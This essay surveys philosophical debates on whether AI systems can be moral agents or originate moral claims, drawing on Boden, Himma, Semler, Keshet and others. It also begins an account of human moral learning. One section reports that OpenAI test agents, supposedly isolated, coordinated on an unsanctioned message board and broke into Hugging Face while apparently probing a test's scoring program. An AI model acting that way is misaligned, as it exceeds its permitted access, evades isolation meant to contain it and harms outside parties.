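# Can AI Systems Be Moral Agents or Originate Moral Claims, and How Do Humans Do It?

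## What does it mean for a machine to make a new moral claim?

Adult humans are the standard example of moral agents, beings that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly hold responsible for what they do. They also sometimes reach moral views that nobody taught them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial system could do either. The debate draws on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, and, since chatbots began to answer moral questions fluently, on experiments with machines. People are physical systems too, so anyone who says that a machine could never reach a moral view of its own should have some explanation of how a brain does.

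Michele Campolo, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems behave as they should), asks readers to imagine that AI technology existed in the year 1500. How would they build a machine that condemns witch hunts and gives convincing reasons for doing so, when many of the people around them approve of the hunts?

Imitation will not work, because an AI that learned its morals by copying the people of 1500 would also copy their approval of witch hunts. If a builder who opposed the hunts wrote that opposition into the machine, it would only repeat the builder's opinion, and a builder who favoured the hunts could write in the opposite just as easily. The machine has to start from what people in 1500 knew and believed and reach a conclusion that many of them rejected, without anyone giving it the answer. The date makes the problem vivid, since readers today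 have no doubt that the hunts were wrong. Campolo says he is really trying to solve the same problem for the 21st century, where nobody knows the answers.

The machine's answer might depend on a new fact rather than a new moral principle. Suppose it worked out that nobody can raise a storm or kill a cow by sorcery. Together with a rule that the witch-hunters themselves would have accepted, that courts should not kill the innocent, this fact implies that the hunts are terrible. The conclusion is a new moral claim, but it comes from an old moral premise and a new fact. Suppose instead that the machine concluded that burning a person alive is wrong even if she did everything in the indictment. Reaching that conclusion requires a change in what counts as a reason, which correcting the facts about sorcery would not provide. Campolo does not specify which sort of explanation would meet the challenge,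 but the second conclusion looks much harder to reach from the standpoint of 1500.

### Saying it, originating it, believing it, acting on it

A moral claim is a statement that something is right, wrong, good, bad, owed or forbidden. "Witch hunts are terrible" is a moral claim, but "There are no witches" is a factual one, even if moral judgments depend on it. A machine might produce a moral claim, originate it, believe it or act on it, and evidence that it does one of these is often weak evidence that it does any of the others.

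In the least demanding sense, a machine makes a new moral claim when it produces a sentence that states one. A program that joins "it is wrong to" to random phrases will eventually print "it is wrong to burn witches". It will also print "it is wrong to butter bread", and neither sentence will be the result of moral reasoning.

Language models produce far better moral sentences. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, which teaches it grammar, facts and styles of argument. Developers then usually train it further to answer as they want, for instance by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer, and many now also reward correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the moral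 reasoning of these models is "way better" than that of an average human, because a person can take in only so many books and social experiences, while a model has in effect read the internet. That breadth is a good reason to expect sensible moral sentences from a model, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that any particular one is the model's own, since it may come from the text the model was trained on.

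To originate a claim is to arrive at it through one's own processing of reasons, rather than being given it or copying it. A machine could do this without believing the claim. For example, a machine taking part in a university disputation in 1500 could be told to attack the trials. It could argue that the confessions come from torture, that people under torture will confess to anything, and that the same method would therefore convict the judges, even if no text in its library contained this argument. If it were told an hour later to defend the trials and worked out an equally new argument in their favour, it would have originated two opposing claims without believing either.

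Belief requires more stability than that. A system that believes a claim expresses it across differently worded questions, draws further conclusions from it, and revises it in response to reasons and evidence but not to a change of phrasing. (Some philosophers would add that only a conscious being can believe anything. This description covers what belief does and leaves that question open.) People ordinarily believe claims they did not originate. Most children who think stealing is wrong got the idea from adults, but they still believe it. A machine would be in the same position if its training left it with a settled disposition to treat cruelty as wrong in everything it went on to conclude.

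A machine's actions need not match the moral claims it makes, if it makes any. A mechanical clerk might conclude, in case after case, that the accused should go free, but still draft the death warrant because its builders rewarded it for drafting warrants. A crude filter that blocks any warrant containing the word "witch" would save lives without making any moral claim.

Some evidence suggests that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes nine pre-registered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, of whether people make this inference, which it treats as an apparent misconception. The paper contrasts the inference with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The mechanical clerk is a small example of this gap between intelligence and goals, since nothing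 is wrong with its reasoning.

The machine of 1500 plainly has to originate its claim and defend it. It is less clear whether it also has to believe the claim, since a magistrate who found the argument convincing would have no obvious need to ask whether the machine believed it.

### Agents and patients

To be a moral agent, a being must at least act on a moral claim for a reason, rather than by accident as the jammed filter does. Whether a machine would also need consciousness or anything else is a separate dispute. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it is also an agent. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, since people can wrong it but nobody blames it for crying through the night. Most adults are both. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be an agent without being a patient, so that people could hold it to account but could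 not wrong it.

Moral claims that strike people as new are often claims about who counts as a moral patient. In Campolo's present-day example, some people now regard the suffering of wild animals as a problem, including that of snakes and insects, which people tend to find repellent. Campolo takes this as a case of moral belief running against evolved gut reactions. He considers the objection that concern for snakes is just empathy, which also evolved, extended a little further than usual. He answers that people who lost their empathy would find it harder to care about others but would not stop completely, because the concern rests partly on their capacity to reason and generalise.

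He offers this as an opinion about human psychology, but it also matters for machines. If reasoning can only extend what instinct has already supplied, a machine that starts with different instincts, or none, may reason very well and still reach conclusions far from human morality. But if reasoning can produce some moral ideas by itself, a machine might arrive at part of human morality without sharing human instincts.

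### New to whom?

A claim can be new in two senses, which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished for creativity in general. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is therefore also psychologically creative. A moral claim can likewise be "new to the speaker" or also "new to the record".

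An idea can be a person's own even if someone else had it first. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, published in Interalia Magazine, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves no less credit because Shakespeare used the image first. But the image would be less clearly hers if an adult had been talking around the topic, nudging her towards figures of speech and mentioning one or more of the key ideas.

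Even the modest claim that a moral idea was new to the speaker is hard to establish for a language model. The model has read *Macbeth*, or many quotations from it, and the person typing the question often gives hints without noticing. The claim is easier to establish for a child whose reading we roughly know.

To meet Campolo's challenge, a machine needs only to make a moral claim that is new to it. A machine that condemned the witch hunts would succeed even if someone else had already condemned them, provided it had not got the idea from that person. Novelty to the speaker is also what matters in studying how brains come to judge acts right or wrong, because, as Boden remarks of creativity, the psychologist's puzzle is how a person could come up with an idea they had never had before, regardless of who had it first. It is also what matters when asking what a physical account of a new moral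 view would contain, whether language models reason about morality or repeat what they have read, and whether a machine could arrive at new moral views the way humans do.

In its more ambitious form, the question of whether a machine has yet said anything morally new is whether it has made a moral claim that no one had recorded before. A view that is new to a society may or may not be new to the record. The first person in a town to condemn its customs may have read the argument in a foreign book, reached it alone after others had reached it elsewhere, or been the first anywhere to make it. Telling a moral discovery from a mistake is hardest for claims new to the record, because there is no earlier debate to check them against. The question of whether a causal explanation of a moral view undermines it arises for old views as much as for new ones.

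Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise, and they apply fairly well to morals. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody first classes a respectable legal procedure as cruelty. The second is to explore an existing style of thought and find something in it that nobody had noticed, as the argument that the courts were breaking their own rule against killing the innocent might do. The third and most radical is to change the style of thought itself, so that a previously unthinkable idea becomes possible. The claim that even a guilty witch should not burn might have been such an idea for some people in 1500.

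In 2010 Boden doubted that machines would soon combine ideas subtly, because that requires a store of knowledge as rich as a person's. Language models have since gone a long way towards supplying that store. The second difficulty she raised has held up better. She wrote that it was relatively easy to make programs that produce startling new pictures by randomly changing their own rules. It was hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to pick out the good pictures, so a person had to choose them. In scientific work such as designing drug molecules, people could often write down the criteria and leave the selection to the program.

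A program that prints "it is wrong to" in front of random phrases generates thousands of new moral claims, but nearly all of them are worthless. An originator of moral claims must also be able to tell which ones are good. A central question is whether anyone could write down a test for good moral claims, as chemists do for molecules, or whether humans will always have to pick them out.

Alan Bundy raises a related objection in a comment on the National Humanities Center essay. He argues that when a computer transforms a style of thought, it usually follows higher-level rules for changing rules, and that the human programmer who wrote those rules had already done the tough part. This objection is stronger against the programs he had in mind than against a system that learned its higher-level habits from examples, although one can then say that the tough part was already done in the examples.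 But as Boden points out, people also pick up their styles of thought from the culture around them, and nobody concludes that humans never have ideas of their own. To ask what must be true of a person's thinking for an idea to count as theirs is to ask about the idea's causes.

### Causes and truth

A physical account of a moral claim explains how brain, body and surroundings caused someone to make it. For a woman in 1500 who watched a neighbour burn and came to think that witch hunts were wrong, a full account would include the light and sound that reached her, her memories of the neighbour, her bodily reaction, the earlier learning that had shaped her brain, the conversations in which she tried out the thought, and the words she finally said. For a machine, it would include the training text, the changes that training made to the network's internal settings, and the computation that followed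 a particular question.

A causal account of this kind does not settle whether the claim is true. Another villager may have left the same fire convinced that it had saved the harvest, and his conviction has an equally detailed physical history. Nor does the account show that the woman did not think for herself, since weighing reasons is one of the things brains do and a causal account can include it. But the account has to be correct. A computer model may reproduce what people say without working as they do, and Boden treats whether its processes are the ones in people's heads as a further question that is not always easy to answer.

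Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether any are true, including what it would mean for the woman to be right. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, so witch hunts were wrong in 1500 even if everybody approved. Constructivists think moral claims are true when they follow from a certain kind of reasoning or agreement among agents, and that there is no moral truth beyond what such a procedure would produce. Expressivists think moral sentences mainly express attitudes, such as disapproval of burning people, and do not describe facts. Error theorists think moral sentences are meant to state facts, but that there are no moral facts, so every claim that something is right or wrong is false. An error theorist could admire the machine of 1500 and agree that nobody had given it its argument, but still deny that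 its conclusion was true.

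## What must a machine have to be a moral agent?

A machine can do a great deal of good or harm without being a moral agent. The philosopher James Moor divided machines into four kinds by their relation to ethics, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) explains his scheme with a toaster. A toaster that burns somebody's hand is an ethical impact agent, Moor's name for anything with morally relevant effects. If the designer adds a light that warns people when the metal is hot, the toaster becomes an implicit ethical agent, because the designer has built a concern for safety into it. An explicit ethical agent would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn whoever was reaching for the toast. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, also has consciousness, free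 will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires).

The toaster that deliberates is the first disputed case. Formosa and colleagues think that even this toaster would fall short, since it can only make toast and work a light. They would consider calling a machine a moral agent, in a limited sense, only if it could identify and weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new situations.

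Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders asked for much less in a 2004 paper. They require an agent to be interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can act without constant outside direction) and adaptable (experience changes how it behaves). They apply these criteria at a chosen level of description. A person whose mail is sorted by a spam filter sees it take in messages, act unprompted and improve with use. An engineer who can see all its code sees it follow fixed instructions for updating some numbers. Both descriptions are accurate, so on this approach whether the filter is an agent depends on which description is used.

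Floridi and Sanders accept that their standard extends moral agency to animals and to social and legal bodies. The standard helps people trace a harm to the system that produced it and decide which system to switch off. But it leaves out acting for a moral reason, which is most of what people mean by moral agency.

Formosa and colleagues use the same three criteria for what they call basic agency. They grant it to bacteria, which swim towards food and away from poison, but deny it to present AI systems because somebody else fixed those systems' objectives. The contrast is less clear than it looks, because a bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal either, even though nobody else chose it. If a goal can belong to a creature that never chose it, the objection to machines has to be about who supplied the goal.

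### Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma takes a stricter and more traditional view. He holds that a moral agent is accountable for what it does, so it must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. To act freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next.

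To know right from wrong, an agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, recognize which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in the clearest cases. One of Himma's examples is that the rule against murder forbids setting a person on fire.

That case was not obvious to everyone in 1500. Himma's principle against harm has an exception for people who "have done some sort of wrong that would warrant it", and the witch-hunters believed that the exception applied. If knowing right from wrong required getting such cases right, the witch-hunters would not have been moral agents, and nobody could blame them for the burnings. Himma requires only a minimally adequate understanding, which they presumably had. By the same standard, a machine could hold appalling views and still be a moral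 agent.

Experiments on the moral competence of language models can at least address the question of knowledge. The question of free choice is harder, because everything that acts has causes outside itself, such as a machine's builder or a person's parents. The answer depends largely on what Himma means by "direct".

The philosopher Mark Hunyadi distinguishes an agent from an executor of someone else's principles. If someone in 1500 had built a machine and programmed it with his own opposition to witch hunts, the machine would be an executor, however many people it saved. But people also carry out principles their parents and teachers gave them, and at some point most of them stop being mere executors.

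In *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must be intentional, adequately responsive to moral reasons, and autonomous, but need not be conscious. The central example is a "Moral Decision Machine", which holds a database of human moral decisions and applies them with discernment to new situations. Gudmunsen grants that this machine responds to moral reasons just as people do, but argues that it is not autonomous because it always defers to the people whose decisions are in the database. Similarly, a juror who votes to acquit only because her brother told her to may reach the right verdict, but she is relying on his judgment.

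The same worry arises for a language model. It does not look up past decisions in this way, but it learned its morals from human writing and human ratings.

Gudmunsen argues that design can undermine a machine's autonomy even though genes and upbringing do not undermine a person's, because an agent loses autonomy when the causal source of its actions is another agent. Evolution shaped human moral capacities, but it is not an agent and had no plans for anyone, whereas a designer usually has plans for the machine. Gudmunsen concludes that design undermines autonomy in many cases, but rejects the claim that no designed system could be a moral agent, and proposes letting artificial agents evolve.

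Human upbringing poses a problem for this historical test. If a woman's parents taught her from infancy to hate witches, other agents are behind her belief, but most people would still hold her accountable for acting on it at forty. One explanation is that by then she could have examined what she had learned. Formosa and colleagues emphasize this ability. They think an autonomous agent must set its own goals, choose among a decent range of options, and reflect critically on its values and revise them. They compare present AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because outsiders impose the systems' values through training and the systems cannot critically revise them.

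On that account, where a machine's first values came from would matter less than what the machine could do about them later. Current chatbots can produce criticism of the values their developers gave them, but a conversation ordinarily doesn't change the network's settings. The developers decide whether the criticism changes the next version.

### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Himma also requires consciousness. He thinks that each of the capacities he requires presupposes it, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. He means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to burn one's hand.

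Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent could lack experience. She accepts that an agent's information must be available to its memory and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness. She takes the capacities that seem most likely to require experience and asks whether a being without any could have each of them.

Semler begins with action. On the standard philosophical account, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, and people have many such states without feeling anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and this belief leads her to pack her passport for Zurich, but holding it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and she doesn't need to feel any longing for it. A critic could reply that these states count as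 theirs only because both women are conscious and could bring them to mind. Semler's examples show that a particular belief or desire can be unfelt, but they don't by themselves show that a creature with no feelings at all could have beliefs and desires.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and for Semler having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. One plausible test is whether the thinker can recombine what it knows. For example, anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Pain is the hard case for her, because a being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. It could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

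The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she could not grasp why certain colours make people feel calm or happy. He thinks someone without moral emotions would be in the same position with "morally wrong". Semler answers that the woman can learn which colours calm people, and why, and that it would be strange to say she had no concept of red. This seems right about red, but it would not extend to "wrong" if part of that concept were available only to people who feel guilt or outrage. Neither philosopher has a test for whether it is.

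Responsiveness to reasons is the capacity to recognise considerations for and against an act and to change course because of them. Semler breaks it into parts. Suppose Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the quick way, and take the slower way because of it. He must also be someone who would have chosen differently if the facts had been different, for instance if the quick way had been safe. A being could notice an injury from a description, or from knowledge of what happens in an injured nervous system, without feeling anything. Semler admits that feelings often make people quicker and better at responding to reasons. But feelings also mislead people, who sometimes have to act against the option that feels right.

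The last capacity is moral understanding, which goes beyond following a rulebook correctly. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities it involves. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain the matter in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the relevant facts, and do the same for similar cases. None of these abilities clearly requires experience. People who have never been refugees can understand that being a refugee matters morally, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what it is like to be an octopus.

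Carissa Véliz, one of Semler's doctoral supervisors, takes the opposite view. In 2021 she argued that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a human being that behaves identically but experiences nothing. Véliz holds that algorithms cannot be autonomous or respond to reasons because they cannot feel. In her account, people deciding whether to do something are moved by imagining the pleasure or pain it might cause. They need not have felt every kind of pain, but they need some sense of what pain and pleasure are. Semler's examples of the octopus and the refugee do not refute this view, because everyone who thinks about them in those examples has felt something. Semler acknowledges this gap. She also acknowledges that her conclusion is partly speculative, since nobody has met a being with moral understanding but no experience.

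Véliz's conclusion depends on three premises: that acting for a moral reason requires some care for others, that only a being with feelings can care, and that algorithms have no feelings. Semler could grant that present algorithms feel nothing, and she accepts that a moral agent needs some motive. She disagrees with Véliz about whether care has to involve feeling, and says that an unfelt desire for other people's well-being could also serve as a moral motive. She points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, so they already accept that some moral motives do not aim at a feeling.

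This support is weaker than it looks, because a motive that does not aim at a feeling may still depend on one. A man who sits up all night with a sick friend may not be seeking any pleasure of his own, but he may still feel concern, and the concern may be what keeps him there. A creature without feelings might therefore be unable to have the same motive.

Semler needs the premise that something unfelt could do whatever feeling does in human moral life. The zombie thought experiment cannot establish this, because philosophers stipulate that a zombie does everything a human does. If experience itself plays a causal role in the human brain, a machine without experience would need a substitute, and someone would have to find out whether one exists. Psychopaths often appear in this debate because they read other people's feelings well but share them poorly. They do not settle the question either,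 because they are conscious. At most they are evidence about whether a moral agent must share other people's feelings, and even on that question Semler notes that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or may lack self-control for other reasons.

Gudmunsen argues against the consciousness condition on different grounds: people are competent at telling who is a moral agent, but they do not know which non-human beings are conscious, so they cannot be checking for consciousness. The argument is better evidence of how people use the concept than of what the concept requires, since people recognised gold for thousands of years without knowing its atomic number.

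Semler makes a good case that a being without experience could have the information a moral agent needs. Her case is less complete on blame. She concedes that some ways of praising an agent would be inappropriate if it could not enjoy the praise, and that philosophers who consider emotion central to responsibility will not be persuaded. She thinks a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious, but that no machine is one yet. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have only minimal moral competence. She also argues that they cannot act intentionally, because they have no mental states on either of two leading theories of mental states.

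### Is picking a word a choice?

Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) starts from how language models produce text. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate rule selects one. The rule may always take the most probable token or draw at random from the few most probable, and developers can adjust how likely the draw is to pick less probable ones. When the draw is random, the same model asked twice whether an accused woman is guilty may produce a guilty verdict the first time and a not-guilty verdict the second.

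Keshet says that this variation has nothing to do with free will, and he is surely right. A judge who rolled dice would not be freer than one who weighed the evidence. But it follows that randomness doesn't disqualify the machine from being an agent either. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and that wouldn't settle whether the machine is an agent, which depends on the process that produced the probabilities.

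Keshet's main argument is about that process. Responsibility, he says, requires an agent with commitments, someone who can justify what she did or disown it. A liar is responsible in this way, while a person who hurts somebody during an epileptic seizure is not. To have commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to her and be able to take her acts as her own. When a man sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to him, and he is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. He argues that they learn statistical relations among words without contact with the things the words are about, and that models that also take in images still rely mostly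 on text.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right internal organisation has beliefs. Keshet replies that matching a human's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalism, in the form he describes, concerns the organisation between input and output. A functionalist would say that once an internal state does everything a belief does, there is no further question of whether it means anything to the system. Keshet thinks there is, but he does not say what evidence would answer it. Gudmunsen sides with the functionalists here and compares machines to companies, which many philosophers credit with intentions because of how they are organised.

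Compatibilists hold that an agent can have free will even if everything has a cause, as long as its behaviour responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that language models fail the compatibilist test too, because statistical correlations govern what they do. But that describes the models at only one level, just as a neurologist could describe a judge's deliberation entirely as cells firing even though the judge weighed the evidence. Testing whether a model responds to reasons requires varying the reasons and the wording separately, as with belief.

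Keshet does make the right kind of observation, that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. A model that does this believes neither claim, like the machine that argued both sides of the witch trials. But some models may do this more often than others, and the observation gives no reason to think that every possible model must do it.

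His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that developers use sampling only when the finished model is running. This is true of the stage in which a network learns to predict human text, but when developers later reward good answers, the model first generates its own answers by sampling, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Training then no longer selects only for matching the statistics of human writing, although this doesn't give a model commitments.

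### Good behaviour without agency, and agency without interests

Some writers think people could set moral agency aside and still ask a machine to act well. *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) takes this approach using the ethics of Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is a principle stating what a person means to do and why. The maxim "I will make a false promise whenever I need money" fails because if everyone followed it, nobody would believe promises.

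Kant's critics say that his test ignores context, such as whether someone made a promise under duress. Some Kantians reply that practical judgment picks out the facts that belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu concedes that AI systems are not moral agents and have no practical judgment. But she argues that the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has a functional equivalent of this judgment because it is sensitive to context. In the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she compares such systems to children, who copy honest behaviour before they are moral agents.

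Kant distinguished acting as duty requires from acting because duty requires it, and his shopkeeper who gives honest change to protect his trade does only the former. A machine that formed suitable maxims and followed them would be as useful as the shopkeeper. Children, however, usually grow into people who are honest because duty requires it, and nothing in the proposal would take the machine that far. The proposal also doesn't explain how sensitivity to context would become practical judgment. A transformer's output depends on all the surrounding words, but Kantians would not want a moral verdict to change with the tone of the question.

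Matthew Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, drops the inner conditions. He assumes that language models have no moral agency and proposes ten criteria for judging how well they simulate it, including sensitivity to context, openness to correction, and moral imagination. Under his test, a system can be put to work if it reliably does what a human moral agent would do and gives explanations that people can assess. He accepts explanations that the system composes after the decision, even if they do not report what produced it. That may be sensible for a company choosing software to drive a bus, but anyone asking whether the software acted for a moral reason needs to know what caused the decision.

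Formosa and colleagues consider the reverse case and suggest that a machine might have some moral agency but no interests that anybody could harm. Floridi and Sanders called the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient "utterly unrealistic", since nothing could affect such an agent. Formosa and colleagues, however, tie being a moral patient to consciousness. Even a being with no pleasures or pains, like an idealised Vulcan from *Star Trek*, could consciously register that something had thwarted its interests, but a machine without consciousness could not.

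The suggestion is presented as worth exploring rather than as proved, and it depends on two contested claims, that deliberation does not require consciousness and that moral patiency does. It also makes blame awkward. People usually blame those whom they could also wrong, for instance by blaming them unfairly, and it is hard to see how an unfair accusation could wrong a machine with no interests.

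### Who answered for the attack on Hugging Face

In the AI industry an "agent" is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and the word implies nothing about morality. In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

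OpenAI, not any of the 700 agents, had to answer for this. It published an account of the incident, and Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach.

The attack is hard to reconcile with the idea that present systems only follow fixed routines. The agents coordinated on an unapproved channel and attacked a company outside their assignment. But on METR's reading, they were still working on the test OpenAI had set them, so the attack is weak evidence that they had aims of their own.

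Blaming the agents might not have had a point. When people blame an adult, they ask her to explain herself, to see what was wrong with what she did, and to make amends. METR's investigators examined the agents' reasoning, but an investigator can look for the cause of an event without holding anything to account. Engineers can retrain the model to make a repeat less likely, but training changes a network whether or not it recognises any fault. The zombie in Semler's paper could offer its victim compensation, but an AI agent typically owns nothing and may not outlast its task. If Himma is right, there is also no point in condemning anything that cannot feel shame.

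Blaming an agent would start to make sense if, after being shown what it had done to Hugging Face, it took the harm as a reason and acted differently because of it in later, quite different tasks. Observers could look for this responsiveness without first settling whether the agent was conscious. Until they found it, they could still call the break-in a harm and a serious failure. Semler separates agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. Under that distinction, a machine could do wrong without deserving blame, although she does not think present systems are agents of either kind.

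OpenAI would have been responsible whether or not its model was too. A circus owner who lets a trained thief loose in the crowd is responsible for the thefts, even if the thief is also responsible. Keshet reaches the same practical conclusion by arguing that models have no commitments, so responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

### What people see in machines

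Ordinary people don't always assign blame so carefully. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies of when people perceive moral agency in machines. Human-like behaviour encourages this perception, and the machine's appearance and self-presentation, the observer's age and culture, and high-stakes settings such as the military may also contribute. Tok et al. conclude that people attribute a "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency to machines.

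None of these studies could show that a machine has moral agency. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) describes a questionnaire that the researcher J. Banks published in 2019. It measures what people attribute to a machine, independently of what the machine has. One part covers the machine's morality and the other its dependence on programmers. Tok and colleagues note that few studies have used such a direct measure, so their review also relied on indirect signs such as blame. Blame is a rough sign, because people also blame ordinary machines such as printers.

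Many people are willing to judge a machine morally. In the three surveys that *AI in the Sky* describes, participants read about a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Seventy-two per cent were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51 per cent about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to the machines as to the pilot, but they distributed blame differently depending on which decision the pilot or machine had made. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* found that participants generally credited a human driver with more moral agency than an AI. The difference disappeared in one experiment when both decided to save the person in the car.

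According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people generally see moderate agency in language models, more than in a voice assistant such as Alexa, but almost no capacity for experience. This is close to the combination that Floridi and Sanders called unrealistic, an agent that nobody can wrong. People seem to find such an agent easy to imagine, but that does not make the idea coherent.

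These perceptions can move blame away from people who deserve it. In the experiments in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants blamed an AI more for doing something plainly wrong, such as showing racial bias, when they were led to see more mind in it. The paper also examined whether the AI could become a scapegoat for the programmers and companies behind it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) raises a similar worry about chatbots and cars that people see as having as much moral agency as a corporation.

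Some evidence points the other way. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) reports that the results of psychological experiments closely match the view that the people causally accountable for an AI's acts deserve the blame or credit, whether or not they intended those acts. Something similar happened after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had to answer for a break-in that it says its own agents probably carried out.

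The table lists the main conditions for moral agency, with views on both sides of whether present systems meet them.

| Condition | Who requires it | Do present systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity, basic autonomy and adaptability | Floridi and Sanders; Formosa and colleagues, for basic agency | Floridi and Sanders accept that artificial agents can qualify; Formosa and colleagues say that present AI does not |
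| Beliefs, desires and intentions, or other states that are about something | Semler; Gudmunsen; Keshet, who requires that they have meaning for the system itself | Gudmunsen: many already do; Semler and Keshet: no |
| Moral concepts and a basic knowledge of right and wrong | Himma; Semler | Semler: some systems use moral concepts accurately, which may not amount to having them |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Semler; Gudmunsen; Keshet | Semler and Keshet: no; Gudmunsen: possible, but normally without autonomy |
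| Moral understanding | Semler | Semler: no; Brophy: unlikely |
| Free choice or autonomy | Himma; Gudmunsen; Moor, for full ethical agents | Gudmunsen: normally no; Formosa and colleagues: no |
| Taking one's acts as one's own commitments | Keshet | Keshet: no |
| Phenomenal consciousness | Himma; Véliz; Moor, for full ethical agents. Semler and Gudmunsen deny that it is necessary | Véliz: no |

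## How do human brains come to judge acts right or wrong?

Most adults can use moral concepts and respond to moral reasons, but newborns cannot. Philosophers who treat these abilities as conditions for moral agency rarely explain how children acquire them. Psychologists and neuroscientists have explained parts of the process, beginning with how brains learn from outcomes that feel good or bad.

### Learning from good and bad outcomes

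Valence is the felt or functional goodness or badness of a state, which steers learning and action. For most people sweetness has positive valence and a burn has negative valence. An animal that only reacted to such states as they arrived would burn itself again and again, so brains also store predictions about which acts lead to them. A common model of this learning fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

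V is the value the learner currently gives an act, and r is how good or bad the outcome turns out to be. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what fraction of the error the learner adds to V to get the new value.

Suppose a small boy hits his sister for the first time and expects nothing in particular, so V starts at 0. She screams, their father scolds him, and the outcome is worth −8 to him on some arbitrary scale. If α is 0.5, the first three blows change the value like this:

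| Blow | Value before | Outcome | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| Second | −4 | −8 | −4 | −6 |
| Third | −6 | −8 | −2 | −7 |

The errors shrink because the boy's expectations get closer to what happens. If a fourth blow brings neither a scream nor a scolding, the error is +7 and the value rises to −3.5. With a larger α he would learn faster, but one such blow would also undo more of what he had learned.

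Real brains produce signals that behave like these errors. In *Moral Learning* (2016), the philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that these signals occur for food and money, and also for social values such as whether someone turns out to be trustworthy.

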